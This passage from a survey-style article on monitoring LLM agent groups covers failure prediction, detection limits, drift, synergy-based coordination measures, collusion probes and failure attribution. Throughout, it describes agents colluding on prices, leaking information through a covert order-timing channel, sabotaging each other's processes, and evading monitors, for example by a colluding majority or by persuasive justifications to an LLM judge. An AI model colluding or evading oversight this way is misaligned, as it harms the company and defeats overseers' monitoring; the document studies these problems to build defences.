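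A classifier trained on runs already labelled as successes or failures predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.703 to 0.941 across the nine datasets where this could be tested. The highest score was on customer service for a telephone company. The classifier's inputs included message lengths and error rates as well as transition probabilities. A cross-entropy score based on transitions alone got 0.452 on SWE-agent, slightly worse than guessing. A score that needed no labels, combining rejected steps, repetition, run length and similar signs, got 0.747 there and 0.653 on another coding dataset. So a monitor based only on usual behaviour performs much worse than the classifier's best result.

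The gap has a theoretical explanation. The best possible test compares a run's probability under a model of success with its probability under a model of failure. Cho and colleagues prove that the difference between the run's cross-entropies under the two models is exactly this comparison, if each event depends only on the current state. A monitor trained on usual behaviour has only one of the two models, so it cannot make the comparison.

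A simple live monitor flags an agent when it loops. On SWE-agent, it had an F1 score of 0.904 after about a third of the run. However, flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because most runs failed. The monitor's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 84 per cent of the successful runs.

Only one of the twelve datasets comes from multi-agent systems. All 184 of its runs are failures, so it can't be used to test whether the method distinguishes failed multi-agent runs from successful ones.

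### Predicting a violation before it happens

A learned model can also estimate which states a run is likely to reach. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each step between them. Experts choose yes-or-no conditions that describe a state, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen, and mark which states are unsafe. The program then learns the probabilities by counting steps in recorded runs.

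In purchasing, the conditions might separate fresh requests from overdue ones. Suppose 90 per cent of fresh requests are approved and 10 per cent become overdue. Of the overdue requests, 70 per cent are approved and 30 per cent end in a payment without approval. The chance of a violation is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent for a fresh request and 30 per cent for an overdue one. A monitor that intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.8 would not act on a fresh request, where that probability is 0.97. It would raise an alarm as soon as the request became overdue and the probability fell to 0.7, before any payment was made.

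The choice of threshold matters a great deal. In a driving simulator with seven test scenarios, Wang and Wei got these results:

| Alarm when the probability of staying safe is below | Warning time before a violation | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warnings came at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe run, so they are worthless. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

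A household agent running on GPT-4o-mini had unsafe outcomes in 41 per cent of its tasks. When the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt, unsafe outcomes fell to 14 per cent, but completed tasks also fell, from 59 to 48 per cent. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe outcomes to 3 per cent but left only 10 per cent of tasks completed. Wang and Wei trained each chain on 30 runs, although they calculated that at least 185 are needed to guarantee accurate estimates.

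ProbGuard depends on experts choosing good conditions. Cho and colleagues ran it with event names instead of those conditions. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72 on five datasets, while their own method scored between 0.70 and 0.94. This is a fair test of how ProbGuard would perform at a company without such experts, but not of how it performs when used as its designers intended.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns the event types too. A neural network sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 types, and a second network with a small running memory estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. The training runs need to be labelled only by whether they eventually succeeded. *PrefixGuard* sets the alarm threshold at a level that about 10 per cent of successful runs held out from training would exceed.

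At that setting, the monitor warned of 56 to 93 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods caught as many or more, but their alarms came just before the run ended. Huang and colleagues also derive small state machines from the learned event types by merging histories with similar risks. These had 5 to 32 states on average and kept about 91 per cent of the network's score for ranking risky runs above safe ones.

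Written rules can make a learned state machine more precise. In one learned state, the average risk of failure was 13.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues added a rule that an agent must read data between any two changes. Among histories ending in that state, the risk was 9.8 per cent where the agent had obeyed the rule and was ready to make another change, and 30.8 per cent where it had broken the rule.

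### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

Batista de Melo, Ashrafiamiri and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether behaviour is correct and whether it is normal. Purchasing has examples of all four combinations:

| | Usual | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | an approved order for office chairs | an approved order for pumps during a flood |
| Forbidden | a split order in a department that always splits orders | a payment without approval |

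An anomaly detector flags the pumps but misses the split order. Batista de Melo and colleagues call any behaviour "emergent" if it is unusual or not permitted, so by their definition a single faulty program can have emergent behaviour.

The SAFER system runs two detectors together. The first, runtime verification, checks nine fixed properties, such as each component being in only one state at a time. The second is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record to five numbers and estimates how probable the original record is, given those numbers. A record contains the components' joint state, the next joint state, two timings and the condition that triggered the step. If the probability is too low, SAFER can restart the system or restore its last normal state.

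According to *Reasoning About Emergent Behaviors at Runtime*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, SAFER had an average F1 score of 83 per cent on four example systems. In their tests, Batista de Melo and colleagues altered one part of the record at a time and fed the result straight to the detector. These tests measure how well the detector recognises altered records, but they don't show whether real faults would alter the records in similar ways.

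The dissertation also describes DRIVE, which looks for dangers to a whole group by checking local properties of its members. In a case study of truck platooning, where trucks follow each other closely in a convoy, DRIVE detected every violation of the safety properties and took at most 11 milliseconds per query. Local checks suit a convoy because no two trucks in the line collide if each keeps a safe distance from the one ahead. They would not suit the ten purchasing agents, who together overspent their department's budget while staying within their own limits. A company would also need to know how often DRIVE raises false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything also detects every violation.

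Training a monitor on task outcomes still leaves harm undefined, because a failed task may be harmless and a successful one may break the rules. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs from a simulated shop against five rules, such as sending refunds only to permitted accounts. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 broke a rule, as did 19 of the 94 failures. Just over half of the runs that broke a rule therefore succeeded, and a monitor trained to predict failure is not trained to flag them. Cho and colleagues' classifier scored an encouraging 0.894 on the only one of their datasets with safety labels, but it needed those labels for training.

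### The smallest possible error

However a monitor learns, the overlap between usual and deviant behaviour limits how well it can do. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of what the monitor receives when the system behaves as usual, and $P_1$ the distribution when it deviates. A test flags some set $A$ of observations. Its false alarm rate is $P_0(A)$ and its miss rate is $1-P_1(A)$, so

$$P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A) = 1 - \bigl(P_1(A)-P_0(A)\bigr) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

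TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The two error rates therefore add up to at least one minus this distance. A test that flags exactly the observations that are more probable under $P_1$ achieves this minimum, so no larger network or better algorithm can reduce the total error further with the same observations.

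For example, an attentive approver might decline 5 per cent of requests and an inattentive one 1 per cent. If the decisions are independent and the monitor receives nothing else, these are the tests with the smallest total error:

| Requests observed | Flag the approver if | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it approves | 95% | 1% | 96% |
| 100 | it declines at most 2 | 12% | 8% | 20% |
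| 200 | it declines at most 4 | 3% | 5% | 8% |

A single decision gives the monitor almost no information, but a day's decisions are enough for a fairly good test. However, more data helps only if the distributions differ. An approver that ignores the justifications and refuses a random 5 per cent of requests produces the same distribution of approvals and refusals as the attentive one. The distance between the distributions is then 0 for any number of requests, so the two error rates add up to at least 100 per cent. To distinguish the two approvers, the monitor would also need the justifications.

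### When harm is rare

Error rates that sound low can still produce mostly false alarms. If 100 out of a million runs are harmful, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of harmful runs and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. Checking all the alarms at ten minutes each would take roughly 1,680 hours.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common harmful runs are. Detecting more of the harmful runs would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise the 9,999 false alarms. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of harmful runs, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000 harmless runs, for half of its alarms to be real.

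Showing that a monitor rarely raises false alarms takes a lot of data. At its strictest setting on SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3 per cent of the failures. But the test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true false alarm rate could easily be a few per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.01 per cent, they would need about 30,000 successful runs without a false alarm.

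A second check can reduce the workload. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 10,089 flagged runs would leave a manageable 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. However, both checks may well make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a legitimate order for pumps during a flood because it is unusual.

### When usual behaviour changes

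The distribution of usual behaviour can change after a monitor is trained, which is known as drift. For example, a company might replace the model behind its agents, find new suppliers or change its approval rules. A monitor that keeps its old model of usual behaviour then flags harmless runs, or misses deviations that the new behaviour makes harder to distinguish.

Cho and colleagues provide some evidence on replacing a model. They built a machine from the tau2-bench runs of four language models together, and it could follow every model's runs perfectly. This is less impressive than it sounds, since each model's runs had helped to build the machine. A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's. Average fitness was then still 0.96 to 0.99, so the permitted steps carried over well. The failure predictor carried over less reliably:

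| Dataset | AUROC on the model used for training | AUROC on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 |

These changes replace the model but keep the same tasks and tools. Huang and colleagues have not measured how PrefixGuard performs on new tasks or agents, and Wang and Wei do not update their Markov chains during operation.

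Updating the model regularly takes little work when the machine consists mostly of counts, but the monitor then also learns from deviations it has missed. If the approver's refusal rate starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth every month, a company with 4,400 requests a month has 220 refusals in the first month and about 198 in the next. Chance alone often causes a difference of 20, so a monitor that compares each month only with the previous one would probably raise no alarm. A year after the first month, the approver refuses only about 62 requests, and comparing that month with the first would reveal the change immediately. The company should therefore keep an old reference period, even though comparing against it will also reveal legitimate changes that someone then has to explain.

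The training data may also contain the deviation from the start. If the approver was already inattentive when logging began, the monitor learns inattention as normal behaviour. The rule that discards transitions seen only once offers little protection, because two payments without approval in the log are enough to add that step to the learned machine. Similarly, agents were already using the package repository at OpenAI as a message board in June, so a monitor trained on that month's traffic might have treated July's messages as normal.

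Training only on successful runs removes some deviations from the training data, but it would keep the 21 runs in the simulated shop that succeeded despite breaking a rule. SAFER takes its training data from software generated from the specification, before the system goes into service. This keeps later faults out of the data, but the generated software only imitates the finished system's timing, so a bad estimate could make normal operation look anomalous. SAFER also requires a specification, and many companies use learned monitors to avoid writing one.

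## Measuring coordination across a group of agents

A monitor that has learned each agent's usual behaviour can miss a deviation that exists only in the agents' combined behaviour. Suppose two purchasing agents tell a supplier each day whether the company would accept a higher price. Agent 1 places its daily order in the morning or the afternoon, following a list of coin tosses. Agent 2 has the same list, and orders in the same half of the day as agent 1 if the answer is no and in the other half if it is yes. If both answers are equally likely, each agent's order times look like coin tosses, but the supplier receives both orders and can work out the answer by comparing their times.

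### Information that no single agent carries

Let 0 stand for morning and 1 for afternoon, and let the answer be 0 for no and 1 for yes. The answer is then the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two agents' bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

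Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

For agent 1 alone, every combination of its bit and the answer has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. Every logarithm is therefore 0, and the bit carries no information about the answer. The same is true of agent 2. For both bits together, each row has probability 1/4, while the denominator is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1, so the pair carries one bit of information, which determines the answer.

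Comparing the two logs with each other would not reveal the leak either, because the agents' bits are also independent of each other. The monitor needs both logs and the answer, so somebody has to know or guess which outcome to compare the logs with.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

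Redundant information (Red) is available from either source alone, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergy (Syn) only from both together. The parts must also satisfy $I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$ and $I(X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$. In the leak, both sums are 0. If no part can be negative, Red and both unique parts are 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. If both agents ordered in the afternoon whenever the answer was yes, each would carry the whole bit, and all of it would be redundant.

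### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a guessing game. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know the other guesses or how many agents are playing.

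Identical agents usually can't win. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 253, and every agent halves the remaining range each time. At one point they all guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too low. Later they all guess 26, for a total of 260, which is too high. No whole number is left between 25 and 26, so to win, the agents have to make different guesses, for example with seven guessing 25 and three guessing 26.

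Riedl ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1 in each of three randomised conditions. The *Plain* prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. *Persona* also gave each agent an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. *ToM* (theory of mind) kept the identities and also asked each agent to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

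Let $X_{i,t}$ be agent *i*'s guess in round *t* minus an equal share of the target, and let $V_t$ be the group's total minus the target. Riedl sorted these values into "high" and "low" and applied three tests:

- **Emergence capacity** asks how much two agents' current guesses reveal jointly, and not separately, about their next pair of guesses. It is the Syn part of $I(\{X_{i,t}, X_{j,t}\};\,(X_{i,t+1}, X_{j,t+1}))$, and the group's score is the median over all pairs.
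- **The practical criterion** asks whether the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

- **The coalition test** calculates $I_3$, the information that three agents' guesses jointly carry about the next group error. Subtracting the information from the best pair among them gives $G_3$, the amount that the third agent adds.

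With so few rounds, chance alone produces positive scores, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled copies of its own data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys stable roles. Another moved short blocks of rounds to different times, which disrupts coordination over time. Riedl also used simulated agents that only halve the range as a baseline.

Here are the main results after subtracting the typical score of the shuffled data. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect:

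| | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity on their own | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero, all groups (*p*) | 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.02 |
| $I_3$ above zero, all groups (*p*) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

Groups in all three conditions showed some sign of synergy, but the agents' guesses jointly carried information about the group's future error only with the ToM prompt. In that condition, a third agent added almost no information beyond that from pairs ($G_3$ was around zero), so pairs account for this result. Agents' roles were also more distinct with identities, and most distinct with the ToM prompt.

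The practical criterion works much less well on single groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of them had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The strong results come from pooling hundreds of groups, which a company with one group of purchasing agents can't do.

Some conclusions also change with the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and removed simple time trends, the Plain and Persona groups showed emergence capacity but the ToM groups did not (*p* = 0.99). When he used the simulated agents as the baseline, only the ToM groups showed it (*p* = 0.025). He prefers the second analysis because it removes what agents would do without coordinating. This is sensible, but a monitor whose result depends on the number of bins would be hard to trust.

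Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups did better when they had both (*p* = 0.014 for the interaction). Riedl suggests that redundancy keeps the agents aimed at the same target while synergy lets them fill different roles.

Results were mixed for four other models. Llama 3.1 8B solved between 5.5 and 14 per cent of games, while the larger Llama, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved between 51 and 75 per cent. In pooled tests, emergence capacity was significant for all four models, but the practical criterion was not significant for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini. Qwen3 agents often kept reconsidering what the others might do, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess when this happened. All of these results come from one game, which he chose because it rewards complementary behaviour.

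### Why the choice of measure matters

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should stop inferring synergy from a group's good performance. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. This definition is more precise than most earlier ones, though it leaves several choices open.

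The vulnerability search that Anderson cites, from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), illustrates the problem with performance comparisons. A swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the swarm's vulnerabilities were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per vulnerability. The swarm's larger total may therefore be due more to its freedom to choose where to search than to cooperation.

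Information decomposition has a difficulty of its own, since it gives three equations for four unknowns. Somebody has to define one of the parts, and the definition affects the result. For example, suppose a purchase goes through only if two approvers both sign, and each signs half of the requests independently. Together their decisions carry 0.81 bits about the outcome, and each decision alone carries 0.31. The amount of synergy depends on how we measure it:

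| Method | Synergy |
|---|---|
| Set redundancy to the smaller of the two separate amounts | 0.50 bits |
| Find the most that could be published about the outcome without revealing either decision | 0.31 bits |
| Subtract both separate amounts from the joint amount | 0.19 bits |

The first method, minimum mutual information, gives 0.31 bits of redundancy for two approvers who decide independently. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge this and describe the method as an upper bound on redundancy. For the second method, the company could publish only whether the approvers agreed. This would not reveal either decision, but a disagreement would show that the purchase had failed. The third method gives synergy minus redundancy, so its result can be negative.

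Riedl used minimum mutual information as a robustness check and called it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. The equations imply the reverse. Solving them for synergy gives

$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \mathrm{Red},$$

so a larger estimate of redundancy makes the estimate of synergy larger too. This does not overturn his findings, since he also used another measure and compared the results with shuffled data, but the check is less strict than he suggests.

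Riedl and Rosas say that no redundancy measure is best for every problem, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. They recommend reporting a second measure and varying the time lag, the outcome and what counts as a part. A full decomposition becomes impractical for six or more sources, so studies of larger groups usually use pairs or summary scores instead. Tests on pairs would miss a leak that used the XOR of three agents' bits, because any two of those bits carry no information about the answer.

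The practical criterion covers synergy among larger combinations of agents, but redundancy can hide it. If ten agents all copy the same unchanging random bit and the group signal is that bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, because the shared bit is subtracted once for each agent. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out synergy.

### Testing while the agents are running

Riedl calculated his scores after the games had ended. A monitor could recalculate them after every round, but it would have little data. With two bins, a pair of agents has four possible combinations in one round and four in the next, so the monitor must estimate 16 probabilities. Sampling noise makes independent variables look related. A standard approximation puts this false information at

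$$\frac{(4-1)(4-1)}{2N\ln 2} \approx \frac{6.5}{N}\ \text{bits}$$

for *N* pairs of successive rounds. That is almost half a bit after 15 rounds, and it takes about 650 observations to bring it down to 0.01. Shuffling corrects the average error but not the scatter around it. When Riedl used only the first ten rounds, the practical criterion was significant only for the ToM groups, and again only after pooling.

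Detecting a stronger or better-understood relation takes less data. If the company suspects the XOR leak and knows the true answer for each day, it can check whether the order times match it. Honest agents' order times would match seven days in a row with probability 1/128, or 0.8 per cent, so a week of data is enough. If the leaking agents deliberately make mistakes so that the times match on only 60 per cent of days, detecting them with 90 per cent probability and a 1 per cent false alarm rate takes about 320 days.

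These figures assume that the company knows which two agents to check. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If it tests every pair at the 1 per cent level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{45} \approx 36\%.$$

Testing all 120 groups of three raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 70 per cent. Repeating the pair tests every hour would produce about 11 false alarms a day.

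The company can keep the overall rate for one round of tests at 1 per cent by testing each pair at 1/45 of that level, about 0.02 per cent. This works even though the tests are not independent, as each agent belongs to nine pairs. The stricter level slows detection, so the perfect leak now takes 13 days to find and the 60 per cent leak takes about 570. It also requires more computation, because each test needs around 4,500 shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the number Riedl used for his main analyses, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.5 per cent.

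Another approach sets one threshold for the whole run. The company takes many honest runs, records the highest score any group of agents reaches at any time in each run, and chooses a threshold that only 1 per cent of these maxima exceed. This accounts for all the tests at once, including repeated tests over time. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built a live monitor with a threshold for whole conversations. It uses scan statistics, a method of searching for an unusual subset among many units, and works even when the number of colluding agents is unknown. But when they reworded the agents' prompts, the guaranteed false alarm rate no longer held, so the threshold needed recalibrating.

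### Coordination or shared habits

Agents' actions can be reliably related even when the agents aren't coordinating. Copies of one model often make the same choice because they have the same training and similar instructions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have the same branch name at least 35 per cent of the time (18/30 × 17/29). A monitor designed on the assumption that agents choose independently from thousands of names would treat such a match as strong evidence of a secret agreement.

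Agents also made the same choices as each other in other experiments. Several independently titled their stories "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents earn more if they all cooperate but each can gain by betraying the others, they all betrayed each other at the same moment and lost most of their earnings.

Anthropic's pricing game is harder to interpret. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each with the same wholesale price and instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board of listings.

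The first result is clearly collusion. Anthropic calls the second one collusion as well, but matching prices alone don't establish this. In the textbook version of the game, competing sellers undercut each other until they all charge the wholesale price, so their prices match without collusion. Matching well above the wholesale price would suggest that competition had failed, though it could still come from a shared habit. Anthropic reports neither the price level after removing the channels nor a test that distinguishes collusion from a shared habit.

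One such test would compare sellers in separate markets with the same costs. If their prices match as often as those of sellers in the same market, a shared habit is the more likely explanation. Another test would change only one price on the board. If the other sellers follow, they are responding to the board. This would show that the board is the channel, but it would not prove an intention to collude, because every seller might have the habit of copying the board. The company running the market could then hide or delay the listings. If the prices matched without the board, using different models would work better.

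Mixing models makes monitoring harder, however. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes a monitor that uses models' internal states as well as their public bids to detect covert coordination in simulated auctions. One part measures how an agent's hidden state influences the distribution of actions, so it addresses causation as well as correlation. The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when all agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. With identical models, the AUROC stayed at 0.917 or above in markets of up to 100 bidders. The monitor needs access to the internal states of at least some of the models, so few companies could use it on other organisations' agents.

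### Detecting unusual agents in a graph

Researchers have also adapted graph-based anomaly detection to language-model agents. Each agent is a node in the graph, and each communication channel is an edge. The detector classifies an agent as anomalous or normal based on its messages and its position in the graph.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train such a detector without examples of attacks. It works as follows:

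1. Convert each agent's reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Combine this vector with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole group.
3. Add random noise to some vectors from normal runs, and train a network to separate these from the unaltered ones.
4. In live use, score each agent by how little it resembles the rest of the group, and cut the channels of the highest-scoring agents.

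Miao and colleagues placed three compromised agents in each group and tried malicious prompts, poisoned memories and attacks through tools. BlindGuard's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.94, depending on the attack and the graph's layout. DOMINANT, an older general-purpose method, scored as low as 0.36, which means it tended to rank honest agents as more suspicious than attackers in that setting.

G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks, scored at least 0.94 when the attack type was familiar. When it was trained on malicious prompts and tested on poisoned memories, its score fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard, which learns from normal behaviour, scored 0.73 to 0.79. This supports training on normal behaviour when future attacks are unknown. But in Miao and colleagues' tests, both detectors always flagged the three most suspicious agents, and every group contained exactly three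 attackers. In a real group without attackers, the same rule would cut off three honest agents.

The scoring rule also assumes that attackers are unlike the majority. Suppose six of ten agents collude and send almost identical messages. The other four send honest messages that resemble each other but not the colluders'. If similarity is 1 within each set and 0 between them, a colluder's average similarity to all ten agents, including itself, is 0.6, and an honest agent's is 0.4. The detector would flag the honest agents first. It would also be unlikely to flag sellers who all post the same price.

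*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar assumption. Its detector averages the representations of a conversation to find its theme, then scores agents by their distance from that theme. It does this for both whole sentences and individual tokens, so a reviewer can see which words raised the score. *SentinelAgent* (2025) looks for anomalies in nodes, edges and whole paths through the graph, and adds a language model that can intervene. Checking paths seems more promising for group behaviour. It could, for example, flag a request that reaches the payer without going through the approver, even if each message looks normal.

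Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on ordinary mistakes. In *MAADBench*, they had groups of agents solve simulated escape rooms and used known answers to label every step as correct or wrong. They collected 5,200 runs on five models and tested 25 detection methods on a subset of them. The methods depended heavily on labelled examples, and their accuracy varied with the model behind the agents. They had particular difficulty finding the first error in a chain, which is the most important one to catch in live monitoring. However, the labels mark mistakes in individual steps, so these results give little evidence about whether the detectors can find collusion.

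### Whether the coordination does harm

Like the other kinds of emergence, synergy does not show that a group is doing anything wrong. The rule that both approvers must sign produces synergy in every purchase, and the company introduced it to prevent fraud. In Riedl's game, a group wins by making complementary guesses.

A group can also fail because it has too little synergy. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so that the shared facts supported the wrong option and the private facts supported the right one. Groups running on most of the models tested chose the right option in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose it. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose it in about 85 per cent of cases.

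Agents can also cause a lot of damage without coordinating. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for the same software, they disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs to kill each other's processes. In many runs, the damage stopped only when the agents began to coordinate and agreed on a truce, so an alarm for coordination would have missed the damage and gone off at the truce.

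Detectors for collusion face the same problem. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The paper's probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction.

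Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss two options for four rounds and then vote. Some members may secretly push for the worse option. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction to collude and refused it, to test whether detectors respond to collusion or only to the instruction. The NARCBench probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second published detector, which they rebuilt, flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. An alarm from either detector would mostly show which agents had received the instruction.

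Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and had chosen freely whether to collude. The probe could distinguish those that joined from those that did not, even after the instruction was removed from the text (AUROC 0.73), so the models' internal activity contains some trace of the decision. The probe is a weak alarm, catching 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Their live monitor caught 93 per cent at the same false alarm rate, but it relied mostly on detecting which agents had received the instruction, so it would be a poor guide to which had agreed to collude.

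The timing of the test also matters. A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for that option before the vote, so a monitor that reads only the conversation has little evidence to use.

To measure harm, a monitor needs a statement of what the group is supposed to achieve. *Colosseum* (2026) judges collusion by how far a coalition's actions serve an unintended objective at the expense of the group's intended one. Its measures are based on regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. If two purchasing agents steer an order to a supplier that charges €900 when an equally good one charges €800, the regret is €100. An agent that overlooks the cheaper supplier causes the same loss, so the company would still have to find out whether the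 two agents had coordinated.

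## Judging behaviour by its meaning

A requester that splits a large order into three small ones produces the right events in the right sequence, at an ordinary rate and without help from any other agent. These orders differ from three honest purchases only in their purpose. If the log includes justifications and messages, a language model can use them to assess that purpose.

The company might state its rule in one sentence: orders above €1,000 need a manager's signature, and nobody may divide an order to avoid this. A monitor could then work like this:

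1. It collects the events of each requester's recent purchases, along with the text the agents wrote.
2. It gives this record and the rule to a language model, the judge, and asks whether any action conflicts with the rule.
3. The judge returns a verdict, the events it relied on and a reason.
4. If the verdict is "forbidden", the software holds the next payment until a person has read the reason.

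This requires neither a complete state machine nor months of recordings. But the monitor could detect the first deviation only because it could decide exactly whether a run was permitted. The judge can only estimate this, and there is no proven limit on how often it will be wrong. The company can measure the judge's error rate on runs with known answers, but that rate may not hold after a change of model, or against an agent that writes its justifications to persuade the judge.

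### Naming what went wrong

A judge that answers in its own words is hard to test, because two differently worded reasons may describe the same fault. A taxonomy gives the judge a fixed list of faults to choose from. Cemri and colleagues published one called MAST in 2025. With six expert annotators, they studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The inattentive approver would belong in the third group.

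They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The annotators reached 0.88. If chance alone would produce agreement in 20 per cent of cases, this corresponds to actual agreement in about 90 per cent. The categories came out of repeated rounds of such tests, so newcomers would probably agree less.

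This kind of labelling is harder for language models. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested models on labelling whole debates between agents unaided. They sometimes recognised broad categories, such as a failure to reach consensus, but did badly on detailed ones. They had particular trouble deciding whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. A monitor needs to get this right, because an approver that corrects itself before the payment has done no harm.

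### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, a judge has to name the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose a requester misreads a price list, the approver approves the wrong amount and the payer pays it. Correcting the approver's mistake would also have prevented the wrong payment, but the requester's mistake came first, so it is the decisive error.

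Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or nearly half an hour on each. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled these by discussion. So even an excellent judge would probably disagree with some of the final labels.

Two groups have recently tested newer models on these runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked the models directly for the answer. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, used a program that links each step to the later steps that use its results, marks suspicious steps, traces how each error spread and then looks for the correction that would have saved the run. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. DeFA correctly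 identified step 16 as the source of the error.

| Judge | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original methods (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
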